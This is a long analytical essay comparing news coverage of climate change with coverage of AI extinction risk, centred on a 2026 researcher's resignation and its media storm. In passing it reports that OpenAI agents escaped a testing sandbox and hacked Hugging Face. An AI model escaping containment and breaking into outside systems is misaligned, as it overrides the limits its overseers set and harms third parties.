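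UN climate summits raised coverage in all three countries, and campaigning by international environmental groups also had a strong effect. Extreme weather affected coverage only in Germany. *Climate Change Coverage* (Schmidt, Schäfer and Ivanova, 2013) summarized the result for journalists as "More Politics, Less Weather".

Monthly figures can hide a five-day heatwave, so the method may have underestimated the effect of weather. Weekly figures from nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021 do show that extreme weather increases coverage, though mostly by less than UN summits do. On average, 1.56 percent of the papers' articles were about climate change. The opening week of a summit added 0.8 percentage points, and the extra coverage over five weeks totalled 2.6 points. Extreme rainfall added about 0.9 points over two weeks. A heatwave added only 0.2 points in one week, even though heatwaves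 kill more people in Germany than any other kind of extreme weather.

The newspapers covered the heat but seldom connected it to climate change. For every five or six extra articles about a heatwave, only about one extra article mentioned climate change. This probably also explains why Lee and colleagues found no effect from hurricanes. Climate protests, by contrast, produced more than three extra climate articles for each extra article about the protest itself.

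German reporters have become more willing to mention climate change in stories about heatwaves. Heatwaves had no clear effect on climate coverage before 2012 but a measurable one afterwards, as scientists began to publish studies of how much warming had contributed to particular disasters.

Attention to climate change also varies with conditions in each country. *Media coverage of climate change* compared 2008 coverage in 113 newspapers from 41 countries. Coverage was higher in countries with better regulation and lower where unemployment trends were worse, while average income made no clear difference. One year's data can't establish the causes, but the unemployment result fits the idea that people can only worry about so much at once.

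### Why summits bring attention back every year

Summits suit newsrooms because editors know the dates long in advance and can book flights and commission background articles. In the German papers, climate coverage was already higher in the week before a summit opened. At the summit, reporters can cover speeches, leaked drafts, angry delegates and negotiations that usually run past their deadline. Scientists and campaigners have good reason to publish reports in the same fortnight, because the journalists they want to reach are already writing about the subject.

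But the average summit falls well short of a media storm. It adds 0.8 percentage points to a base of 1.56 percent, a rise of 51 percent, which is about a third of what Boydstun and colleagues' test requires. A few summits, such as Copenhagen in 2009 and Glasgow in 2021, received much more coverage. Most produce a modest rise that fades in a few weeks and returns the next year, which helps explain why climate change has stayed in the news for decades without often dominating it.

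### Jacob Coxon's resignation

AI extinction risk had no such annual event in 2026. It became headline news because of one man's posts on social media.

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a seven-post thread, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

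The reported view counts differ, but they cover different dates and probably different posts. PBS News Hour opened its 9 September programme with the story and reported more than 70 million views. *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published by the left-leaning outlet Zeteo on 10 September, reproduced the post about the end of the decade, which showed 24.1 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, gave 169 million for the thread by 13 September. The larger figures seem to refer mainly to the opening post. None of the figures is a count of people, since the same person can see a post several times.

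Coxon's former colleagues began to agree with him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied to Coxon's post about the end of the decade 83 minutes after it appeared. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. His reply had 40.2 million views by the time Zeteo reproduced it, more than Coxon's post.

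Others followed, including current OpenAI employees and a researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not go as far as Hubinger. He said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, though he called the pace of development terrifying.

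Television coverage followed just as fast. By Wednesday night, Coxon had told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he most feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Coxon also spoke to Bret Baier on Fox News and to Ari Melber on MS NOW, where he said it could be "lights out" for humanity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* said he had gone from obscurity to prominence "literally overnight".

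### The replies

The replies kept the story going after Coxon had spoken. Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for about four months, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not dismiss him. According to paddo, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building AI. He also called publicly for "pacing at the frontier". Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*.

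The American government disagreed. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Donald Trump said "I don't have any" when asked whether he had concerns about AI, and on 14 September he called the fear of extinction a hoax. Members of Congress from both parties were more worried. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

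Trump's remark gave political reporters a dispute to cover, with the president on one side. AI danger was the "consensus top story" on the three big American evening newscasts that day, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). The remark then gave partisan commentators something to discuss. On Fox News' website, *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026) compared the networks' reporting to past "panic" over global warming. The Fox News channel defended the AI industry in the week ending 20 September, according to *Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a newsletter's summary of 20 hours of the channel's output.

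On 29 September, AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments at the White House, which gave the media a government event to cover. Houck (2026) complained in *We Are DOOMED* that ABC and CBS criticised the absence of government regulation the next day.

Graham, Bonilla and Houck write for or about conservative media and object to the coverage they describe, so they are unreliable judges of whether it was hysterical. Their evidence that the coverage aired is more reliable, because media monitors like these record what the networks broadcast and usually link to the clips.

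### Why this warning spread when others had not

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead work on controlling advanced AI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter about the pace of development.

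| Warning | Main message | Reach on X | Public mood and recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | Little organised opposition to data centres |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Opinion turning against data centres |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | No figure reported | Majority against data centres; OpenAI models reported to have escaped a test environment |
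| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 100 million views within days | As in July |

Sharma is the closest comparison to Coxon because he left the same company seven months earlier. Coxon's post got at least 70 times as many views in one day as Sharma's did in two. Commentators have given several reasons for the difference.

**The Hugging Face break-in.** OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thinks the incident gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Coxon referred to it on CNN, though The Daily Wire, a conservative site, objected that hacking a website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. In 2023, reporters had no such example and little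 to go on except opinions.

Surveys from three organisations showed that a majority of Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg argues that this gave Coxon an audience that was already angry with the industry. His argument is reasonable, but people can oppose data centres because of their electricity bills without believing that AI will kill anyone. None of the polls he cites shows that opponents of data centres were the people who spread the warning.

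**Jobs.** Fear of unemployment was already enough to make a post go viral in February. That month, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote on X that AI could eventually automate almost all knowledge work, and his post had more than 55 million views in 24 hours (Kahn, 2026, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*). X users paid little attention to Sharma's resignation the same month, so fear for jobs alone can't explain why they noticed Coxon's.

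The July letter is a harder test for the other two explanations. By then, most Americans opposed data centres, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox, apparently the same incident as the break-in. The letter came from a group of people more senior than Coxon, yet it had far less effect than Coxon's warning. The public may have needed two more months to absorb the news. If not, the break-in and the anger over data centres helped Coxon's warning spread but weren't enough to start a storm of coverage.

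Coxon's wording was much starker than the letter's. The letter asked for support for tools to pace development, a request few people would repeat to a friend. Coxon said everyone could die, said when, and attributed the belief to the people doing the work. Lichtenberg calls Leike's resignation post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it complains about one company's priorities. Coxon also told Axios that he had given up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they vested, which made it harder to call his warning a sales pitch.

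The quick confirmation from current employees may have mattered even more. When an unknown former employee makes an alarming claim, a reporter normally asks the company and gets a denial. This time, the head of alignment science publicly agreed before most American newsrooms opened the next morning, and the chief executive largely agreed later that week. Similarly, in 2023 the heads of the AI companies endorsed the extinction warning within a month of Hinton's resignation.

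Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it makes others more likely to repeat it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, and a fairly arbitrary event can start one, such as a popular account sharing a post at the right moment. We therefore can't judge whether Coxon is right from the number of views.

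The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a similar view in his newsletter, Interconnects. He describes the resignation as a "fairly innocuous event" in an environment that had changed, and thinks Coxon had no idea what was coming. The changed environment explains why the story could spread so far, but the same explanation would apply equally to the July letter. Most likely, Coxon's date and the confirmation from his colleagues started the wave of coverage, while public anxiety about AI determined how far it spread. Nobody can be sure, because there are only a handful of cases and they differ in many ways.

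The coverage evidently did not depend on strong evidence. Forlini criticises Coxon for offering no documents, no specific examples of negligence and no proposal for what to do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies believe, but says the media too rarely separate this from his speculation about the future. Two weeks later, in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage still left readers without enough answers.

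### How large the storm was and how long it lasted

The September coverage meets most of Boydstun and colleagues' criteria. It appeared suddenly, in many outlets, and lasted well over a week. The Stochastic Parrot's *Six Couches, One Letter, and a $5,000 Check* (2026), an automated comparison of news reports, found reports of the resignation at every outlet in its sample on Sunday 13 September. From the first reports to the complaints about the White House summit, the story ran for at least three weeks, longer than the 16-day average at the *New York Times*.

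No one seems to have published a count from Media Cloud, Google Trends or the television archives for these weeks, so the coverage's share of the news is unknown and the only descriptions of its size are impressions. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) calls it a "tidal wave", but columnists use such language freely. Eleven months earlier, the Fox News columnist Howard Kurtz had already asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", though whatever happened that month left much less evidence of a wave.

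The storm is more impressive because it came in a busy month for news. In the same week, the Republicans held a convention before the midterm elections, and Trump proposed sending every adult American $5,000. *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) lists both beside Coxon's warning as subjects for one episode of a Fox News media podcast. The outlets in the Stochastic Parrot's sample also covered the $5,000 proposal. So a storm can develop alongside other big news, although a war or a hurricane in the same week might have stopped this one.

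Evidence on how much coverage remained by late November is even thinner. On Saturday 28 November, Trump posted that people should say "Super Intelligence, not Artificial Intelligence" and that the head of the US financial regulator would soon make the term mandatory. The Stochastic Parrot's *A term push hit the Sunday shows; the word did not move* (2026) found the subject on the next day's political programmes, though none of the nine newsrooms it examined had adopted the president's term. AI was still getting airtime, but as a dispute over vocabulary. Only a proper count would show whether the programmes spent any time on extinction.

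### What keeps each subject in the news

Summits guarantee climate change some coverage each year. Reports from the UN's climate panel also guarantee coverage, but less often, and they added about 1.1 percentage points to climate coverage in the German papers over two weeks. Protests add less in any one week, but their effect lasts about a month. Disasters also happen every year, but many stories about them don't mention climate change.

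Scheduled events such as summits ensure that climate change keeps getting some coverage, but the amount varies. A summit attracts fewer reporters when an important government stays away, and campaigners can't hold huge protests every year.

AI coverage depends less on fixed dates, but it has many more sources of news. Companies release products throughout the year, each with a demonstration and people to interview. Financial news provides another steady supply of stories. In 2023, CJR found that business channels regularly covered the companies behind the chatbots, while cable news channels gave them less time. But a 2024 chart from the GDELT Project showed that investors' interest alone did not keep OpenAI in front of a general audience.

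Reporters have no particular reason to mention human extinction when a company releases a new chatbot or rises in value. Coverage of that risk therefore depends on other events, most likely incidents, lawmaking and warnings from insiders.

Incidents with AI systems are the nearest equivalent to extreme weather, because they are unplanned and give reporters something concrete to describe. Whether they add to coverage of extinction risk will depend on whether reporters present a hacked website, for example, as an ordinary security failure or as an early sign of machines that humans can't control. The link between such an incident and extinction is also harder to establish. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming changed the odds of a particular heatwave, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a hacked website and extinction.

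Lawmaking can keep a subject in the news for months, because a bill brings hearings, amendments, lobbying and votes. Public disagreement between politicians also helps, and American politicians disagreed less openly about the climate in 2025. In September 2026, the president called the fear of AI a hoax while senators from both parties shared it, which gave political reporters better material. Voluntary commitments produce less news than a bill, unless a company breaks them or misses a deadline.

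Insiders' warnings are the least dependable of the three. Coxon's success may encourage other researchers to resign publicly, but the novelty could wear off, as it did after 2023. A warning backed by a new kind of evidence, such as internal documents, would probably get more coverage than another estimate of the odds.

If AI developers sell shares to the public, their finances could prompt coverage more regularly. Garfinkle expects the stock market to test fears about AI repeatedly once that happens. A listed company has to describe its business risks to investors and answer analysts' questions every quarter, so financial reporters would have fixed dates for asking about catastrophe. Anthropic was still planning its share sale in September, while Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its own until at least 2027.

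## Whether AI has pushed climate out of the news

Stories that mention AI now outnumber stories that mention climate change by about five to one. AI coverage surged in 2025, while climate coverage shrank. People who say AI pushed climate out of the news could mean several things.

People who say AI has pushed climate out of the news might mean that AI takes up more of the news, so every other subject gets a little less, and climate loses no more than sport or health does. Or they might mean that AI took over the particular slots and reporters that climate used to have, for example because an editor moved an environment reporter to the AI beat. But the two changes might also be largely unrelated, with AI coverage growing because of the technology and climate coverage shrinking because of politics, wars and layoffs.

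AI extinction risk can't have displaced much climate coverage in any of these versions, because it took up too little of the news before September 2026.

### Zhu's zero-sum theory

The public arenas model implies that one issue's gain is another's loss. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) built a "zero-sum" theory of agenda-setting on this idea and tested it. At the time, a network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable channels had added a lot of airtime, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had added issues. Audiences had limits too. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

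In simplified form, Zhu's equation is:

change in concern about an issue = b × (news about it × concern about its rivals) − c × (news about its rivals × concern about it)

The gain, "recruitment", happens when news about the budget deficit, for example, draws in people who were worried about a war. The loss, "defection", happens when war news draws away people who were worried about the deficit. The numbers b and c measure the strength of these effects. Zhu multiplies news by concern because extra deficit news can't draw anyone away from the war if nobody is worried about it. The news and concern on the right-hand side come from the week before, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect.

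The test covered 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991, when many Americans were worried about the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict or the recession. Zhu counted stories on these subjects on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening newscasts, then compared the counts with 16 polls in which people named the country's most important problem.

The deficit and the war competed as the theory predicts. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again during the military buildup, and deficit news drew people away from the war around the government shutdown in October. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributes to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people from the other two issues, but these two effects were not statistically significant.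 Zhu still includes them in counting four of the six relationships as competitive.

This is only modest support for the theory. The three issues accounted for only about 40 percent of poll answers, and Zhu had to assume that people moved among these three and no others. The test also concerns what people worry about, so it can't show that editors drop one subject to make room for another. But the recession result suggests that a big story can help another issue if reporters connect the two, which is relevant to AI and climate.

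### What earlier crises did to climate coverage

The best measurement of climate losing news space comes from Switzerland. For *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, Rauchfleisch and colleagues (2021) collected about 1.06 million items that 34 Swiss news outlets published between April 2019 and October 2020. They fitted a statistical model to the daily number of climate articles through January 2020 and used it to estimate how many would have appeared later without the pandemic. The actual number was 46 percent lower, a loss of about 60 articles a day.

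Displacement probably doesn't explain all of that loss. The pandemic disrupted the school strikes and postponed the Glasgow summit, which left fewer climate events to report. The model was also trained on an unusually busy period for climate news, and coverage might have fallen even without the pandemic. Still, COVID-19 at times took up as much as 70 percent of Swiss news coverage, so it very likely reduced coverage of other subjects.

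The drop was just as abrupt in the United States. Digital Content Next (2020) reports that climate's share of articles on major American news sites fell from 1.5–2 percent to consistently under 1 percent in early March 2020. The GDELT Project's *The Climate Crisis Is Displaced By Covid-19 Coverage* describes a similar drop on television. Yet worldwide climate coverage reached its highest level on record the following year, so a subject can recover quickly after losing news coverage.

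Smaller crises have had less consistent effects. *Muted by a Crisis?* (2020) examines 14,333 items that mentioned climate change in Finland's leading newspaper, *Helsingin Sanomat*, from 1990 to 2020. After the financial crisis, coverage settled at a higher level than before 2007, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that environmental reporting declines in hard times. *Media coverage of climate change*, the 41-country comparison for 2008, found less climate coverage in countries with worse unemployment trends. Djerf-Pierre, whom Rauchfleisch and colleagues quote, studied 30 years of television news and found that economic and war news crowded out environmental news during crises.

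The Finnish study also lists other reasons why coverage dropped after its peaks: a summit ended, the winter weather was normal, politicians and business leaders stopped talking about the subject, or reporters got tired of it. If any of these happens while coverage of another topic is rising, that topic can appear to have displaced climate. For example, an article in The Conversation reports that the BBC gave immigration slightly more time than the environment in 2007 and six times as much in 2014. Immigration may have taken the environment's airtime, or the two may have changed independently. The same uncertainty applies when comparing coverage of AI and climate.

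### The arithmetic of a general squeeze

AI takes up much less of the news than COVID-19 did at its height. Simon found it in about 10 percent of English-language stories from January 2025 to June 2026. He gives no figure for the years before ChatGPT, so let's assume 4 percent. If every other subject shrinks in proportion as AI grows, then:

new climate share = old climate share × (1 − new AI share) ÷ (1 − old AI share)

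If climate starts at 2.0 percent, its share falls to 2.0 × 0.90 ÷ 0.96 = 1.875 percent, a loss of about 6 percent. AI's assumed starting share makes little difference. Even if AI had grown from nothing, climate would have dropped only to 1.8 percent, a loss of 10 percent.

In FAIR's data, climate's share of stories on American national news sites fell from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 1.3 percent in 2025, a drop of about 46 percent. If AI coverage had displaced all other topics proportionally, climate's share would have fallen only to 2.25 percent, a decline about a seventh as large as the actual one. Even that is probably an overestimate, because many stories that mention AI didn't replace other stories. For example, a report on a bank's profits would have run with or without a paragraph about chatbots.

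So a proportional squeeze on all subjects can explain only a small part of the decline. AI could explain more of it if climate lost more than its proportional share. For AI to explain the whole drop, 1.1 of the 6 percentage points it gained would have had to come from climate. A subject with 2.4 percent of the news would then have supplied 18 percent of AI's gain, about seven times its proportional share. This is possible, since both subjects appeal to science editors and need reporters who can handle technical material. But AI would have had to displace climate coverage unusually heavily, and newsrooms should show some sign of that.

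We also can't subtract the 6 percent from the 38 percent decline since 2021 that MeCCO reports, because MeCCO counts stories, not shares. A newspaper that adds AI stories without cutting anything lowers climate's share but leaves its climate count unchanged. MeCCO's falling count shows that outlets published fewer climate stories, but not what, if anything, replaced them.

### Signs of replacement in newsrooms

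There is good evidence that COVID-19 took reporters away from climate. Chris Mooney, then a climate reporter at the *Washington Post*, wrote in ReportEarth that he and "so many others" switched beats to cover the pandemic. Nobody seems to have described a similar move from climate to AI. When climate desks shrank in 2025 and 2026, managers cited money and priorities. Some justified cutting climate jobs by arguing that reporters on other beats could cover the subject, according to Nieman Reports.

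Climate journalists don't blame AI either. When Covering Climate Now asked more than 30 of them what was competing with their stories, its summary of their answers named the war on Iran, the protests in Minneapolis against immigration raids, and the Epstein files. *A World on Fire Needs More Climate Reporting—Not Less* (Pope, 2026) lists war, immigration crackdowns and rising authoritarianism. Pope also thinks some newsroom bosses got bored with the climate. Climate journalists notice which stories get better placement than theirs, so the absence of AI from their answers is some evidence that it isn't displacing climate coverage. But they might not notice a slower change, such as an editor hiring an AI reporter instead of replacing a climate reporter who left.

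Climate usually loses when editors weigh it against the latest news. A few broadcasters have avoided making that choice each day by giving climate a regular slot. The Spanish-language American network Telemundo concentrated on immigration in early 2026 and got record ratings, but it kept its weekly climate and environment programme, *Planeta Tierra*. France Télévisions replaced the weather forecast on its main evening news with a segment on weather and climate, and its ratings went up.

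### The timing

Worldwide climate coverage peaked in 2021 and fell in 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so AI can't have started the decline.

AI could still have made the decline in climate coverage worse. Worldwide coverage was at 86 percent of its 2021 level in 2023 and 62 percent in 2025, so almost two thirds of the fall came after ChatGPT's first full year. But GPT-4 and the extinction warnings came out in 2023, and climate coverage that year was still the third highest since MeCCO's worldwide counts began. If AI competed strongly with climate for news attention, we would expect coverage that year to have been lower.

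On American news sites, the drop came later. According to FAIR's figures, climate averaged 2.2 percent of stories from January 2021 to November 2024, then 1.2 percent from December 2024 to March 2026. FAIR chose to split the period at Donald Trump's election victory, so the two averages may hide a more gradual decline. AI coverage also surged in 2025, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether Trump or AI was responsible. Trump is the more likely cause, because AI coverage grew too little to nearly halve climate's share unless it mostly displaced climate stories.

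### Wars and politics as competitors

Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, told ReportEarth it was "quite probable" that news outlets were moving coverage from climate to other stories in "a finite news hole". Mooney had suggested that these stories were the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the 2024 election and the second Trump administration.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits the start of the decline better than AI does, but it didn't push climate out of the news, since 2022 was still the second-highest year for climate coverage. The war in Gaza is a more regional explanation. Climate coverage in the Middle East dropped from a high point in mid-2023, and Rogelio Fernández-Reyes, the MeCCO member in Seville, attributes the drop to the conflict there.

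Trump competes with climate differently, because his administration produces so much news at once. Mooney could easily imagine editors constantly pulling climate reporters onto other stories, but he could also imagine them staying on their beat and taking longer over each article. Trump seems to be the strongest explanation for the decline in American climate coverage after 2024, because he fills the news and discourages others from talking about the climate. He is a poor explanation for the earlier worldwide decline.

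The war on Iran was probably not the main reason for low climate coverage in spring 2026, because coverage had already fallen before the war began suddenly on 28 February. Worldwide coverage in October 2025 was 23 percent lower than a year earlier. In February, before the war could have had much effect, it was down 31 percent, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory (2026).

In March, the first full month of the war, the gap widened to 38 percent, according to *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) by the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO). If coverage would otherwise have stayed 31 percent down, the war reduced the number of climate stories by about another 10 percent. The true figure may be smaller, because only one of MeCCO's seven regions had a drop of more than 38 percent, which is hard to reconcile with such a large worldwide fall. MeCCO's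 *The electrostates of the future v the petrostates of the past* (2026) reports a gap of 33 percent in April. The gap kept shrinking, to 2 percent by August, even though the war was still affecting energy prices.

The war looks like an even weaker explanation in American data. In March, the terms "Iran" and "war" accounted for 10.5 percent of coverage on the sites that FAIR searched, about the same share as AI has in Simon's data. Yet climate's share was lowest in January, at just under 1 percent, and had risen to 1.1 percent by the end of March. If the war had reduced all other coverage proportionally, climate's share would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A single heatwave could hide a drop that small, and the western United States had a record-breaking one that month. Even so, the war became as big a story as AI almost overnight without visibly reducing climate's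 share of the news.

One reason may be that the war also produced climate stories. Monthly summaries from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) describe what climate coverage was about, so they can't show which subjects replaced it, but they do show how journalists connected the war to climate change. In March, reporters wrote about Asian countries burning more coal because the war had disrupted gas shipments. In April, the *Guardian* compared countries that depend on oil with those that were switching to clean electricity. In May, MeCCO again found the war at the centre of political and economic coverage, along with a heatwave that broke records in Britain and France. By August, MeCCO described heat and drought across Europe, a flood that killed more than 600 people in Nepal and Tibet, and the oil companies' wartime profits.

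Most stories about the war did not connect it to renewable energy or climate change. FAIR found 5,012 American stories in March that mentioned Iran and oil or gas prices, and only 219 of them (4.4 percent) also mentioned either subject. Coverage was similar after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022, 93 American nightly news programmes discussed petrol prices, and only 18 of them mentioned the climate at all.

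### Whether AI can bring climate back

AI could bring climate change more coverage, much as war news brought the recession more attention in Zhu's study. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and many Americans dislike having them nearby. An editor who turns down a story about emissions might accept one about a gas plant that powers an AI data centre.

The investigative climate site DeSmog has reported that big technology companies are adopting the oil industry's arguments against climate action. Its managing editor, Geoff Dembicki, told Covering Climate Now that people like Mark Zuckerberg are much more visible to the public than the head of Exxon, which gives readers a villain they recognise. DeSmog says these stories have broadened its audience, and it has worked with the *Financial Times* and appeared in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

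The news as a whole shows little sign of a similar effect. In Simon's data, about 0.05 percent of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. Even if all of them existed only because of AI, they added only about 2.5 percent to climate coverage, less than half of what the general squeeze would have taken away. MeCCO's summaries for March to May 2026 quote dozens of stories, none about data centres. Simon also cites an eight-country survey in which only 36 percent of respondents thought the news media did a good job of investigating AI's impact on the climate.

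The count may miss some relevant stories, because a local paper can cover a fight over a data centre, including the power lines, water supply and electricity bills, without using the words "climate change". Data centres will bring climate back into the news only if journalists link them to climate change more often than they did petrol prices.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether AI displaced climate, researchers would need each outlet's daily counts of AI stories, climate stories and all stories. They could then check how climate coverage changed after sudden AI news. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a better test than a product launch, because companies can schedule launches for quiet days, while the date of his resignation had nothing to do with the weather or climate politics. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November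 2023 is also a better test than a launch, although it came shortly before that year's climate summit, when climate coverage normally rises.

The Swiss method would work here too. A model fitted to each outlet's usual climate coverage, including the summit season, would estimate how much would have appeared without the AI news. Each explanation predicts a different result. If AI news reduces coverage of all other subjects, climate coverage would fall by about the same percentage as health, sport and everything else. If AI replaces climate in particular, climate coverage would fall further than those subjects, especially at outlets where the same desk handles both. If the two trends are a coincidence, climate coverage would be no lower after big AI news than in any other week.

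Any effect of AI news on climate coverage would be hard to detect. If AI rose from 10 to 15 percent of stories for a week and all other topics shrank in proportion, climate coverage would fall by less than 6 percent. The five American papers that MeCCO tracks together published about 84 climate articles a week in November 2025, so they would lose about five, which is less than the normal variation from week to week. Researchers would need data from hundreds of outlets or on many bursts of AI news. They would also have to check the following weeks, since an editor may hold a climate story for a few days and then run it.

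Sudden events can't reveal slow changes in staffing, so the study would also have to follow individual reporters. Researchers could start with bylines, listing everyone who wrote regularly about climate in 2021 and checking what they have written since. The case that AI has replaced climate coverage would be much stronger if many of them now cover AI, and very weak if most have left journalism or moved to politics. Researchers would still have to ask editors why they left some jobs unfilled.

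Nobody seems to have published such a study. Mike Schäfer, the Zurich researcher, told ReportEarth that even explaining the decline in climate coverage would take a much more complex analysis than a chart of MeCCO's counts, one that separates recurring peaks from the underlying trend. Much of the material is available, though. Media Cloud is open to researchers, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues have made their Swiss data public. Records of which journalists moved between which desks would probably take the longest to assemble, because newsrooms rarely publish them.

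## Who supplies the warnings and who disputes them

Reporters can't work out for themselves how much the planet will warm by 2100 or whether a future AI system might kill everyone, so they rely on people who claim to know. Most climate warnings come from scientists at universities and public institutes, and for years fossil fuel companies paid people to dispute them. Many of the best-known warnings about AI extinction come from people who build AI or used to, including the heads of companies that sell it. Critics therefore suspect that these warnings are partly advertising, a charge rarely made against climate warnings.

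### Where the warnings come from

According to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, academic researchers are useful to reporters because they can provide context and evaluate claims, often from a different viewpoint than companies or politicians.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an unusually convenient source for climate reporters. Hundreds of scientists assess the published research for it, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. A reporter can quote that summary as the accepted view without deciding which scientist is right. For other views, reporters can turn to UN summits and campaign groups.

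Nothing in AI has the same authority. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition, published in January 2025, says experts disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Reporters can cite the report to show that experts disagree, but not to settle the question.

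Reporters covering AI risk turn to AI companies, their employees and a few institutes. The companies see their most capable systems before anyone else. Their employees know what happens inside the companies, though many have signed confidentiality agreements. Institutes such as the Center for AI Safety talk readily to reporters, but their founders started them because they already believed the danger was serious.

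Few reporters know the subject well enough to challenge any of these sources. *The case for journalism on AI* estimates that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 cover it part-time. That would be fewer full-time AI reporters worldwide than the *Washington Post* had on its climate desk at its largest. The estimate looks too low, and it comes from Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which raises money to train AI reporters and so has a reason to stress the shortage. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is still small for a subject that appears in a tenth of all stories.

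### Who gets quoted about AI

Companies have dominated AI coverage since before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting at six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

The count probably understates the industry's presence, because many leading AI academics also work for companies. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, held posts at both Google and the University of Toronto for years, so a newspaper could have introduced him as a professor or as a Google researcher. *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, 2019) found that, among the most prominent AI scholars on Google Scholar, those with industry ties got far more news mentions than those without.

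The share was higher still in a later American study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), which examined a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked for commercial technology companies. Civil society groups accounted for only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned, close to the 3.8 percent of voices that charities and similar groups supplied in the Spanish debate on AI risk. The 33 and 67 percent figures come from different countries and different ways of counting sources, so they don't show that the industry's share doubled.

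Barakat also noticed that the paper called company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that it tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they said.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) studied 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published in the year before the generative AI boom. Articles in which only developers or vendors discussed their own tools were more positive than the rest. Overall, though, the coverage was cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with speculation about the future.

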